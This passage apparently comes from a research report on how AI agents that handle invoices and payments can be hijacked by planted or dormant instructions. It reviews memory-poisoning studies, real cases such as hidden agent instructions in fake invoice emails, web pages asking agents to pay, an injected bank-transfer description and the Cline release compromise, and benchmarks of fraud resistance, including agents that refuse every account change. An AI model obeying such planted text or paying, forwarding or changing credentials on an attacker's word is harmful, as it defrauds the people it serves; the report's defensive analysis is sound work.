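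These figures replace those in an earlier version of Leong's paper, which reported that leading models often store such instructions but rarely act on them. He withdrew that finding after discovering that a bug in the test software had discarded the instruction and saved only its label. In the corrected tests, GPT-5.1 obeyed the instruction in all ten runs, and when he put the bug back, it obeyed in none.

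Leong also compared six defences on nine open models. He had chosen models that reliably stored the instruction, and none of the defences stopped them from storing it. The comparison therefore shows only whether a defence prevented the later action:

- Two filters examined the user's request. They had no effect because the malicious text was in a document, which they never saw.
- Two filters examined the retrieved documents. They saw the malicious text but never flagged it.
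- A set of security rules in the agent's standing instructions gave no protection to any of the seven models with repeatable results.
- Removing the tool that reads saved memories reduced attack success to zero on those same seven models.

The document filters probably failed because they relied on small models with limited training. In a separate test, Leong showed the malicious document 50 times to each of three stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All three flagged it every time and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. This result is encouraging, but the test used only one malicious document, and Leong did not build the stronger models into a working agent.

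Removing the memory tool was also less reliable than it first appeared. On three other models, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, attacks still succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs, because the agents went back to the company documents and found the malicious text again. The simple formula leaves out this second route. A company that clears an agent's memory after an attack also has to remove the text from wherever the agent first found it.

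Written prohibitions sometimes worked on newer models. When Leong told two OpenAI models not to follow email rules from memory, GPT-5.1 obeyed the prohibition in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none.

### Memory as a carrier

An agent with memory can save a planted instruction and keep following it in later tasks. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email that misrepresents where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that saves the false preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has gone from its context.

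The test suite has 155 task sequences built from AgentDojo's tasks. It separately measures whether a memory system stores planted text, whether later sessions retrieve it, and whether the agent then acts on it. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Adapting the attack to each memory system raised its success by roughly 2% to 31%.

One of the models in these tests was GPT-5.6 Luna, which never saved the attacker's address in Leong's experiment. The results probably differ because Leong's agents chose what to save, while MemoryDojo's memory software automatically processes a record of every session, including the outside text the agent has read. A cautious model therefore has less opportunity to keep something out of memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, similarly found that agents designed to write and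 retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested two widely used agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, running on DeepSeek and Qwen models. OpenClaw stored the planted rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In new sessions that began with the rule already in memory, OpenClaw acted on it 55.5% of the time and Claude Code 81.7%. Multiplying the two averages for each program gives a rough rate for both storing the rule and later acting on it: 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code.

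Huang and colleagues then added a warning before and after the user's request, telling the agent to ask for confirmation before saving rules from outside sources and before disclosing information because of a saved rule. The rate at which agents saved the rule fell in all six settings, by between 12 and 77 percentage points. But when the rule was already in memory, the agents obeyed it almost as often as they did without the warning.

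Planted text loses its effect at varying rates. Huang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often after five unrelated tasks in all eight of their comparisons, with drops of 3 to 37 percentage points. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) found that planted memories could still take effect after 100 harmless sessions. Their attacks succeeded up to 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and up to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four memory defences cut success to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, but some also prevented the agent from doing much useful work.

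GPT-5-mini followed the planted instruction in six of ten runs in Leong's experiment. His lower rates may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, because he used one fixed text, while Das and colleagues used software that repeatedly revised each attack until it worked.

The broadest comparison is *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind MESA. It tested seven models on attacks that planted either an instruction or a piece of false information in the conversation, in memory or in the agent's reusable procedures. Planted instructions succeeded 8.8% of the time when they could take effect immediately, and about 33% of the time, averaged across the three kinds of storage, when they had to wait for a later request. For false information, the figures were 14.1% and about 56%.

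In their tests, agents wrote the false information into memory or procedures in 68.0% of runs, and 73.2% of those writes led to a successful attack. Multiplying the two rates gives just under 50%, which matches the overall attack success rate.

Many planted instructions that agents stored had no effect at the first opportunity. Li and colleagues gave some of these a second opportunity in a fresh session, without planting anything new, and the share of stored instructions that had taken effect rose from 41.0% to 85.6% on one model. As with GPT-5.4 in Leong's tests, an instruction that has done nothing so far may still be dangerous.

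Results for GPT-5.4 differed between the two studies. It followed the planted instruction in every run of Leong's follow-up, but Li and colleagues' delayed instructions succeeded against it between 0% and 35% of the time, depending on where the agent stored them. One likely reason is that Leong's user had explicitly asked the agent to save company rules, which made the malicious rule seem authoritative.

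### From test tasks to real invoices

These experiments show that a planted instruction can lie dormant when ordinary models and tools are used. They are much weaker evidence of how often such an instruction would redirect a €40,000 payment.

Szczepaniak and colleagues made sure that the agent opened the planted text, but a real accounts-payable agent might never open it. Many of the conditions were simple. Some depended on what a user says in a chat, and an agent that processes invoices automatically may have no chat user. A more specific condition, such as a payment to a particular supplier, could suit an attacker better, but the researchers left conditions tied to a particular user, workflow or date for later work.

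The tests also made it easier for an instruction to lie dormant than it would be in a real pipeline. Usually a single agent read the text, kept it and acted on it, while a real invoice may pass through several agents and companies over weeks. Szczepaniak and colleagues list longer conversations as an open question. Leong had one model write to a memory that another model then read, but the bug affected those runs, and he does not claim that the instruction passed between them through memory.

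The consequences also differed, because most of the memory experiments measured whether an agent leaked information, typically by adding a recipient to an email. A changed payment, by contrast, may still need a manager's approval or have to pass a bank's checks. AgentDojo's simulated bank is closer to the invoice example, but it does not reproduce a company's whole approval process.

Several of the tested models are old, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, and even GPT-5.6 already has successors. A newer model can be more vulnerable than the one it replaces. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 obeyed the planted instruction in one run out of ten, and its successor, GPT-5.1, obeyed it in all ten. A company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models, and run it through to a simulated payment.

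In Li and colleagues' tests, corrupted facts worked more often than planted instructions. This may matter most for payee substitution, which does not need an injected instruction. A false account number contains no instruction for a classifier trained on delayed instructions to detect.

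## What has happened in real systems?

Criminals now write instructions for AI agents into fraudulent emails and web pages, but confirmed victims are rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a security company's May blog post, put the number of known victims of prompt injection at a handful. Since then, attackers have targeted payments more openly, but the clearest harm has come from a changed account credential and an unauthorised software release.

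### Payment: fake invoices for $88,000

On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security saw a wave of fake invoices for about $88,000 each. They appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company, and most went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's own company, included a fake earlier email thread, and mentioned a 10% discount about to expire. Microsoft had reported a very similar campaign earlier in the year.

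The new element was a second message in the same email, hidden from human readers. It contained instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The instructions did not include paying anyone or revealing any data. Sublime published these findings on 26 October, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises them.

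Many companies let an email agent forward messages without asking. Forwarding could help the criminal because an invoice from the financial controller's mailbox looks as if the controller has already seen it. The clerk or agent in accounts payable may then treat a stranger's invoice as internal business. Trent adds that the forwarded email could start an automated intake process. Even if no agent read the hidden part of an email, the visible text might persuade the controller.

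No purchase order would match the forwarded invoice, so the fraud could work only against a company that does not check for one or that pays for some services, such as software subscriptions, without one.

Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some identified the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent does not name the models or say how many behaved in each way. None of the three responses involved forwarding the invoice, so the test gives no attack success rate. It does show that two email agents that look alike could protect a company very differently. A model that leaves the hidden text out of its summary may have ignored it or never processed it, and the user cannot tell which.

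No loss is known, and Trent does not report that anyone paid or that any customer's agent forwarded an invoice. Sublime's software flagged the emails, partly because of signs unrelated to AI, such as a request for money from a first-time sender and a fabricated thread. An email from an attacker replying to a real thread from a supplier's own mailbox would show neither sign.

Sublime Security sells protection against email attacks on AI agents, so it has a reason to publicise them, but it reports that most of the injections it finds in real email only try to convince an AI security filter that a message is harmless. Its overview page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, describes email attacks on agents as fairly new and still changing quickly. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on 7 October that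 Barracuda, another security company, had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

### Web pages that ask agents for money

Some attackers put a request for payment on a website and wait for agents to visit. A mid-2026 report from the security company Zscaler, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes a site that posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. An agent looking for help with a coding error would read that it had to buy a $3 licence key. The key was fake, and the money went to the attacker. The site made the same offer to human programmers.

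Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, then ran it against the site with 26 different models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. Zscaler writes that its results show "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong. They show that some models would pay if they reached the page with a payment tool and no person to consult, but not that any customer's agent has paid.

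The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the site requested, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. The site also took card payments, which the wallet's records would not show, so a few agents may have paid without leaving any public trace. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. An AI system wrote that summary, and Zscaler's report does not support that claim.

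In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, says that payments of $1 to $5 may be small enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. The attacker would need about 29,000 agents to pay $3 each to match one of the $88,000 invoices. Zscaler linked the same attacker to ten code repositories that lead to similar sites, which suggests an attempt to reach many agents. Banker advises users to require human approval for every payment, although a person who approves dozens of small charges a day may not look closely at a $3 licence.

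The same report describes a second site that is closer to payee substitution than the $3 charge, which was an unrequested purchase. The site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing AI systems to treat it as the official site. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when shown it alongside other web pages that did not include the real DeBank site. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown the fake site alone. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. An account number already on file could serve as a similar reference for an accounts-payable agent, if the agent checks it and the attacker has not changed it.

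### A two-cent transfer at bunq

In a case published in April 2026, the security company Blue41 showed that a bank transfer can carry an injected instruction to the AI assistant of bunq, a European digital bank. The assistant reads customers' transaction records to answer questions about their accounts. Those records include a description that the sender of each transfer writes.

In a controlled demonstration, Blue41 sent €0.02 to a bank account and put an instruction in the payment description. When the account's owner asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and displayed a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to log in again. The bank's prompt injection filters missed the instruction because it did not look malicious on its own.

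The instruction stayed in the account history until the customer asked a question, at a time the attacker could not choose. The assistant then followed the instruction on first reading, so this case is a weaker example of dormancy than the delayed instructions in Szczepaniak and colleagues' tests.

The assistant moved no money, and a criminal would still have needed the customer to believe the message. That might not have been difficult, since the message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention real transactions. Blue41 worked with the bank on a fix and confirmed that it removed the vulnerability, which no criminal is known to have used.

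### Credential change: Instagram's support assistant

In May 2026, Meta's AI support assistant changed the email addresses on Instagram accounts for people who did not own them. An account's email address works as a credential because the service sends password-reset links there. Whoever controls the address can ask for a link, choose a new password and lock out the owner.

Like an edit to a supplier's bank details, the change takes nothing by itself. It redirects the next reset link sent to the Instagram user, just as the edit would redirect the next payment to the supplier.

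The attacker was the assistant's user and asked for the change directly, so this was not a prompt injection. The assistant made the change using access that Meta had given it.

The attacker started the process himself and went straight to the step he wanted, rather than altering an owner's genuine request before its last step. He therefore had no reason to plant an instruction and wait.

The system did not check that the person asking owned the account. A web form that changed the address for anyone who filled it in would have had the same flaw, and criminals have long talked human help-desk staff into resetting other people's passwords. An AI assistant can make the problem worse because it answers at any hour and can handle many requests at once. The software behind the assistant should have required separate proof of ownership before changing an address, so that persuading the model would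 not have been enough.

The case still matters for pipelines, because the last step has the same weakness however a request reaches it. Suppose a support system uses one agent to read customers' messages and another to edit their accounts. An attacker might hijack the first agent with an injected instruction, and the second would then receive the request from an agent it is set up to trust. If the second agent changes addresses without proof of ownership, the injection succeeds just as a direct request would. Better detection of injected text would help against the injection but not against someone who simply asks for the change.

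A credential change is also only partly reversible. A platform can restore the old address and return the account, but by then the attacker may have read private messages or persuaded the owner's followers to send money that the platform cannot recover.

### Software release: Cline

The closest match to a hijacked pipeline involves Cline, an AI coding assistant. Programmers can install its command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent that sorted bug reports on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a bug report containing text that the agent would read.

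The agent had no authority to publish software, but it ran on the same automated build system as the process that published Cline's releases, and that process held the publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could hijack the agent through a bug report and use it to tamper with the shared system. When the release process ran later, the tampering would expose its credentials, which the attacker could use to publish a release.

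The main events took less than two months:

- **1 January 2026:** Khan reported the weakness to Cline privately. By his account, several follow-up messages brought no reply.
- **9 February:** Khan published his findings. Cline removed the bug-sorting agent the same day and began replacing its credentials.
- **17 February:** An intruder with a working npm credential published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed available for about eight hours before Cline replaced and withdrew it.

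Khan tested the route on his own copy of the project and never published a false release. The intruder was someone else, who Khan believes found his test material and used it against the real project. Cline confirmed that the intruder used a compromised publishing credential. The public evidence is therefore very strong that the unauthorised release happened, but somewhat weaker on how the intruder obtained the credential.

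Cline also explained that the credential still worked eight days after the public warning because its staff had revoked the wrong one when replacing the exposed credentials. The agent that had provided the way in was removed before the false release, but this did not stop someone who already held the credential.

Cline did not sufficiently separate the agent that read strangers' text from the process that could publish releases. At the last step, npm accepted the new version because the credential was valid, without confirming that Cline's own release process had produced it. Cline has since moved its npm releases to temporary credentials tied to that process, so a stolen long-lived credential should no longer be enough to publish a release.

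Users, and probably some automated systems, downloaded the false version about 4,000 times. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program that the users had not asked for, and left the rest of Cline's program unchanged. Users who had already installed the false version needed to remove OpenClaw themselves. Cline's code editor extensions were not affected. An intruder with the same access could have done more harm by adding software that steals passwords.

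In the route that Khan described, the agent acts on the injected instruction at once, but the tampering has no visible effect until the release process runs. The delay comes after the agent has acted, whereas Szczepaniak and colleagues' instructions delayed the action itself. A test that checked only the first agent for delayed behaviour would miss this. The agent's maintainers might also have judged it safe, since nothing it was allowed to do was hard to reverse.

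### How many cases meet every condition

Only the Cline intrusion plausibly combines an injected instruction, a wait, a high-stakes step and confirmed harm. However, the evidence for the injection comes largely from Khan's account, and the instruction did not lie dormant. There is no publicly confirmed case of a dormant instruction making a company's agent pay a criminal.

Such a case could have happened without anyone recognising it. A company that pays the wrong account may report ordinary invoice fraud, and the FBI's "AI related" label would not show that an agent had read the email. To trace the payment to a dormant instruction, investigators would also need a record of everything the agent had read, perhaps going back months. Criminals have had little need for dormant instructions so far. They already take billions of dollars a year by deceiving people, and the attackers at Instagram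 succeeded with a direct request.

| Case | Did the attack wait? | Was there an injected instruction? | Did it reach a high-stakes step? | Is a loss confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake $88,000 invoices, October 2026 | No | Yes | Not known | No |
| Web pages charging agents $3, mid-2026 | No | Yes | Only in Zscaler's test | No |
| bunq demonstration, April 2026 | Only until the customer asked a question | Yes | No | No, it was a controlled test |
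| Instagram support assistant, May 2026 | No | No | Yes, a credential change | Yes, the assistant changed real accounts |
| Cline intrusion, February 2026 | Yes, until the release process ran | Yes, by Khan's account | Yes, a software release | Yes, about 4,000 downloads of a false version |

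## Do agents notice when payment details have changed?

Any agent that has both account numbers can see that they differ. Deciding what to do next is harder, because suppliers do change banks, and an honest notice of new bank details can look exactly like a fraudulent one. Researchers have built several test suites in which agents handle money or choose where to send something, and attackers often succeed in them. But none of the six main suites measures how well an agent would handle the changed account number on the €40,000 invoice.

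### What a fair test needs

Suppose the buyer's accounts-payable agent receives the supplier's invoice with a new account number on it. A test of how the agent handles this needs five things:

1. The buyer's records contain the supplier's old account number, saved before the test begins. Otherwise the agent has nothing to compare the new one with.
2. The change is plausible. If every fraudulent invoice comes with spelling mistakes and threats, an agent can pass by recognising bad writing.
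3. Some of the changes are honest.
4. The agent can hold the payment and have somebody check the change, and the check gives a realistic answer.
5. The results show separately how many frauds the agent stopped and how much honest work it completed.

A test without honest changes can make a useless agent look excellent. Imagine 100 versions of the €40,000 invoice, all with a changed account number. In 50 of them a criminal made the change, and in the other 50 the supplier has moved to a new bank. Four simple policies would score as follows (the figures in the last row are invented):

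| Policy | Frauds stopped, out of 50 | Honest changes paid correctly, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the account on the invoice | 0 | 50 |
| Refuse to pay any changed account | 50 | 0 |
| Always pay the old account on file | 50 | 0 |
| Ring the supplier on a known number, then decide | 48 | 47 |

If the test had included only fraudulent changes, an agent that refused every change would have earned a perfect score. A buyer who installed that agent would stop paying any supplier that changed banks, and the machine-parts supplier would eventually stop delivering. Paying the old account would be little better, since the supplier may have closed it.

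A combined score can hide the same problem. On a test with 90 frauds and 10 honest changes, an agent that refuses everything scores 90%. In a real accounts department, honest changes probably far outnumber frauds. Suppose suppliers announce 200 changes a year and two are fraudulent. An agent that wrongly blocks 5% of the honest changes will hold up about ten, or five for every fraud it could have stopped. These delays do little harm if a phone call settles each case the same afternoon, but a lot if payments stay blocked until somebody complains.

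Two recent test suites contain useful parts of such a design. *AgentBoundary* (2026) includes four requests about the same $50,000 invoice, two harmless and two harmful. One harmless request uses suspicious vocabulary and one harmful request sounds like routine administration, so an agent that reacts only to wording will get both wrong. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent has to match six supplier invoices against purchase orders and goods receipts. In one version, a receipt changes during the task as an honest correction for rejected units, and the agent must notice that an invoice no longer matches. A test of changed bank details could similarly introduce a new account number after the agent has started work.

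### Instructions planted in a simulated bank

Much of this research builds on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test suite that CAISI later used. It gives agents 11 banking tools and 16 legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a text file. It pairs each task with each of nine attacker goals, such as sending the attacker as much money as possible, for a total of 144 test cases.

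Ordinary code scores each run, partly by comparing the simulated bank's records before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because text that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too. They measured how often attackers achieved their goal. They also measured how often agents completed legitimate tasks, with and without an attack, so an agent that refused to do anything would have scored badly.

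One defence tested on AgentDojo had the agent choose the tools it would need before reading any outside data, then removed its access to the rest. This cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5% across AgentDojo's four settings, because an agent asked only to summarise emails, for example, could no longer send them. But in 17% of the test cases, the user's task needed the same tools as the attack. Payments are difficult to protect this way because an agent that pays bills has to keep its payment tool.

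AgentDojo's standard attacks are no longer very hard to defend against. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed a second language model between the tools and the agent and told it to remove suspicious instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 57.7% to zero. The agent also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, down from 83.0% to 74.1%.

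Bhagwatkar and colleagues interpret the zero as a sign that the attacks were weak, and they also found bugs and flawed scoring in the test suites they used. In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, for example, the injected text overwrites the details needed for the payment. An agent that ignores the injection still can't pay the bill, so the test marks it as failing the user's task even though it acted sensibly.

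The filter would do little against payee substitution, because that attack needs no injected instruction. If the filter deleted the account number, the agent could not pay anyone.

### When only the destination is wrong

Some later tests come closer to payee substitution because the attacker changes only the destination of the agent's action. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) call this a destination hijack in *AgentRedBench*. In one example, the user asks the agent to reply to urgent emails without specifying an address, and the attacker's text supplies one. The destinations in these tests are email addresses, chat channels and people assigned to tasks, not bank accounts, but an agent told to pay this month's invoices also has to find out where to send the money.

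AgentRedBench has 215 scenarios involving 24 business services, such as Gmail and Salesforce, and 42 of them are destination hijacks. A language model writes new attack text for every run and gets up to five attempts. Across all scenarios, attacks succeeded at least partly 32% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. A random set of scenarios would give lower rates, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack had already succeeded at least partly against Claude Haiku 4.5.

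Explicit limits from the user were far more effective. For example, when users told agents to update only one field of a record, attempts to make them change other fields succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model. An instruction to pay only accounts already on file might work as well, though none of the 24 services handles supplier payments. It would also block legitimate changes to account details unless somebody had the authority to approve them.

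Dingeto and Leeney also trained a guard, a small classifier that inspects tool output before the agent reads it. In tests on four services left out of its training, the guard caught 75 of 76 texts used for destination hijacks. A version trained without any examples of destination hijacks caught 81.7% of them. The guard raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless texts, though with so few texts the true rate could be as high as 2.7%. A small version of Prompt Guard 2, one of the classifiers that Szczepaniak and colleagues tested, caught none of the attacks.

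These are strong results, but Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne Technologies, a vendor of agent software, so an independent replication would be valuable. The guard also relies on features that recur in attackers' text, and an altered account number may not have them. The guard raised no false alarms on the harmless texts, but those came from ordinary business tasks, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a supplier's genuine notice of a new account.

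Attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker's aim resembles the user's. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two web-browsing agents, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in StakeBench, a simulated online shop where attackers place instructions in reviews and other content that ordinary participants can edit. When the attacker promoted a product of the kind the user wanted, the two agents bought it in 71% and 79% of runs, compared with 31% and 28% when the product belonged to another category. Payee substitution is an extreme case of this resemblance, since the agent pays the right bill for the right amount and only the account differs.

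StakeBench also records who is harmed. Across its four combinations of agent and model, injected content achieved the attacker's goal in 42% to 69% of runs. Attacks against the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in only about 19% of runs, so a customer who checked only that the shopping was done would miss many of them. Attacks against sellers, such as malicious cancellations, succeeded slightly more often (57% to 60%) and disrupted the user's task about twice as often. Wang and colleagues classify every type of attack on a user or a seller as also harming the platform, for example by bypassing its authorisation rules.

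A redirected invoice payment also harms several parties. The buyer loses €40,000, the supplier goes unpaid while the two companies argue over who bears the loss, and the payment provider has to try to recover the money. Each would need a different figure from a test. The buyer wants to know how often the agent pays the wrong account, while the supplier also wants to know how often it delays a genuine invoice.

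### Comparing the change with older records

The most encouraging observation comes from *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 120 attacks on personal agents that can read a user's files, email and web pages. In one case, an agent received an email from a trusted colleague asking for a change to stored details. The agent compared the email with five other records, which matched one another but not the email. It flagged the message as a likely case of business email compromise because the change was last-minute and came from a single source.

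A careful clerk would do much the same, and the agent needed no warning about that particular email. But Wei and colleagues do not name the model or say how often agents made this comparison, so the case shows only that an agent can do it. Checking that records agree gives no protection if the records have been altered.

The comparison also can't distinguish fraud from an honest change. When a supplier moves to a new bank, its first notice is a single message that contradicts every older record. Such a contradiction gives an agent good reason to hold the payment and seek independent confirmation, but it doesn't show whether the change is real. If the agent in Wei and colleagues' example flagged every such change, it would behave like the policy that refuses all 100 invoices, unless someone followed up on the flags.

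ClawSafety's overall results are less reassuring. Some of its attacks try to replace a legitimate recipient, bank routing number or other destination with a false one. These attacks and a second group that modified files succeeded 30% to 35% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 55% to 70% of the time against GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5. Only 15 to 30 of the 120 cases involve a false destination, and not all of those concern money.

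The software around the model also affected how often attacks succeeded. With Sonnet 4.6, emailed attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 62.5% in Nanobot, another agent program. A company that runs a well-tested model in its own invoice software therefore can't assume the model's published results will hold there.

Whether an agent cross-checks information seems to depend partly on the model. In a StakeBench experiment, Wang and colleagues paired a malicious review with a star rating that either matched its negative tone or contradicted it. The contradiction cut attack success from 55.6% to 19.4% with GPT-5 but made no difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where attacks succeeded 86.1% of the time in both conditions. This kind of check would be of little use in a real shop, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating. Similarly, a criminal who controls a supplier's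 mailbox can make an invoice match the email it came with, so comparing the two provides no independent confirmation.

### Deciding whom to trust

Sometimes no record contradicts a request, and the agent has to judge the person or company making it. In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), the agent works in customer service at a fictional bank, with 17 tools and 698 internal policy documents. It can change a customer's contact details, move money or hand the case to a person. GPT-5.4 Nano plays a caller who is trying to commit fraud and changes tactics when refused.

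In many of the tasks, the right response depends on what the caller said earlier. For example, moving money between a customer's own accounts is usually fine, but the agent should refuse if the caller has already admitted that the money is someone else's payroll. An agent that considers only the latest request would make the transfer.

Four models completed all 107 public tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of them safely, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. Each model safely handled seven or eight of the nine card fraud tasks, but only one or two of the nine involving money mules, who move criminal money through their own accounts. In the category closest to invoice fraud, where a criminal persuades a genuine customer to authorise a payment, the models safely handled two to five of the nine tasks.

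Pai and Xian call these results preliminary because each model attempted each task only once. Gemini 3.6 Flash's true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 73%, and nine tasks are too few to rank models on any one type of fraud. A language model graded the transcripts, with no separate automatic check on whether money had moved, so some runs it marked as safe may have been unsafe.

The scores also came from runs in which the search tool supplied the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the rules itself, its score dropped from 64.5% to 51.0%. Part of that drop may be due to chance, but a company that writes a good rule about changed bank details would still need to make sure its agent finds the rule.

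FraudBench doesn't yet include honest customers, so its scores don't show how many legitimate requests an agent would refuse. An agent that treated every caller as a suspected criminal could score well but would be very frustrating for honest customers. It wouldn't be guaranteed a perfect score, because many tasks also require the agent to recognise the fraud or give the right reason for escalating. Pai and Xian plan to add matching legitimate customers, along with a baseline agent that always refuses or escalates.

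*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested 18 models, including some of the newest in any of these suites. Each model ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times, starting with ¥100,000 each time. The agents bought stock from a list of 576 suppliers, of which 152 were fraudulent and the rest honest. Some of the fraudulent suppliers inflated their prices or charged for worthless memberships. Others took full payment and then sent defective goods or only 60% to 70% of the order.

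An agent that refused to buy from anyone would lose nothing to fraud, but it would have nothing to sell. The main score is the money left at the end of the year, and a separate measure gives the share of order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers. Results for seven of the models show how loosely the two are related:

| Model | Order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Average final assets |
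|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥259,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥805,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.41% | ¥498,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 6.13% | ¥416,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.59% | ¥702,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥1,431,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥1,100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most by a wide margin but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. It could afford the losses because most of the frauds were bad deals that still delivered some usable goods. A payment to a substituted account brings nothing in return, so a business can't absorb the loss in the same way.

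The fraud figures varied so much across the five runs that the standard deviation was larger than the average for 15 of the 18 models. GLM 5.2 was tested at two settings and sent 1.99% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers at one and 19.68% at the other. With five runs at each setting, chance could account for a good part of that gap.

The models approached fraudulent suppliers at similar rates, but GPT-5.6 Sol went on to place an order after 31.7% of its approaches, the highest share, and Claude Opus 4.7 after only 4.0%, the lowest. The agents were also slow to learn from bad experiences. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent bought more than once. However, no message told the agents which supplier had sent a bad batch.

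Fan and colleagues' results are useful evidence about choosing suppliers. So is work on sellers that overcharge, which *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) covers in its tests of software that monitors agents' payments. But in E-Commerce Bench the fraudster is the supplier, and the money goes where the agent meant to send it. Payee substitution redirects the payment, so an agent could choose every supplier well and still lose the €40,000.

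### What the test suites leave out

The six suites measure different things, so their percentages can't form a single ranking.

| Test suite | What it measures | Models tested | Is honest work scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Obeying planted instructions, including in a simulated bank | Ten models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o | Yes |
| AgentRedBench | Sending messages or tasks to the wrong place, among other attacks | Eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes |
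| FraudBench | Resisting a fraudulent bank customer | Four with full results, led by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not yet |
| E-Commerce Bench | Spending on fraudulent suppliers | Eighteen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Yes, as profit |
| StakeBench | Harm to shoppers, sellers and the shop | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, as disruption of the user's task |
| ClawSafety | Leaks, false destinations and other harm by personal agents | Five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 | No |

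OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, but none of the six suites has results for them. These models may well do better, but the results from E-Commerce Bench don't support assuming so. Claude Opus 4.8 sent a larger share of its spending to fraudulent suppliers than Opus 4.7 did, and GPT-5.6 Sol sent a slightly larger share than GPT-5.5.

The biggest gap in the six suites is that none reports how often an agent correctly pays a supplier that really has changed its bank account. An attack success rate of 5% could therefore come from a careful agent or from one that blocks nearly everything, and a buyer comparing two products could not tell which.

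The six suites also lack a realistic call-back, in which an agent has someone phone the supplier on a stored number and then acts on the answer, although FraudBench's agents can pass a case to a person. Without a call-back, an agent has to guess whether a convincing change of payment details is genuine, so its score reflects how suspicious it is by default. It would be more useful to measure whether the agent asks for a check at the right moments and waits for the result.

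*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a task that comes close to testing this. An agent must flag invoices whose bank account number doesn't match the supplier file, despite tampered guidance designed to make it dismiss real mismatches. Since the task already includes the older record and the changed number, researchers could make it a fuller test by adding suppliers that really have changed banks and a simulated person who makes the calls.

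Such a test would need many cases. If an agent stopped all 50 frauds in the earlier example, it could still miss up to about 6% of frauds in general, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 frauds without a failure.

A company could assemble much of this from its own files, because its accounts department has emails in which suppliers announced genuine changes. Copies of those emails with a different account number could serve as the fraudulent ones. The two versions would be identical apart from the account number, so an agent could handle both correctly only by having someone check with the supplier.

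## Can software that watches payments catch a substituted payee?

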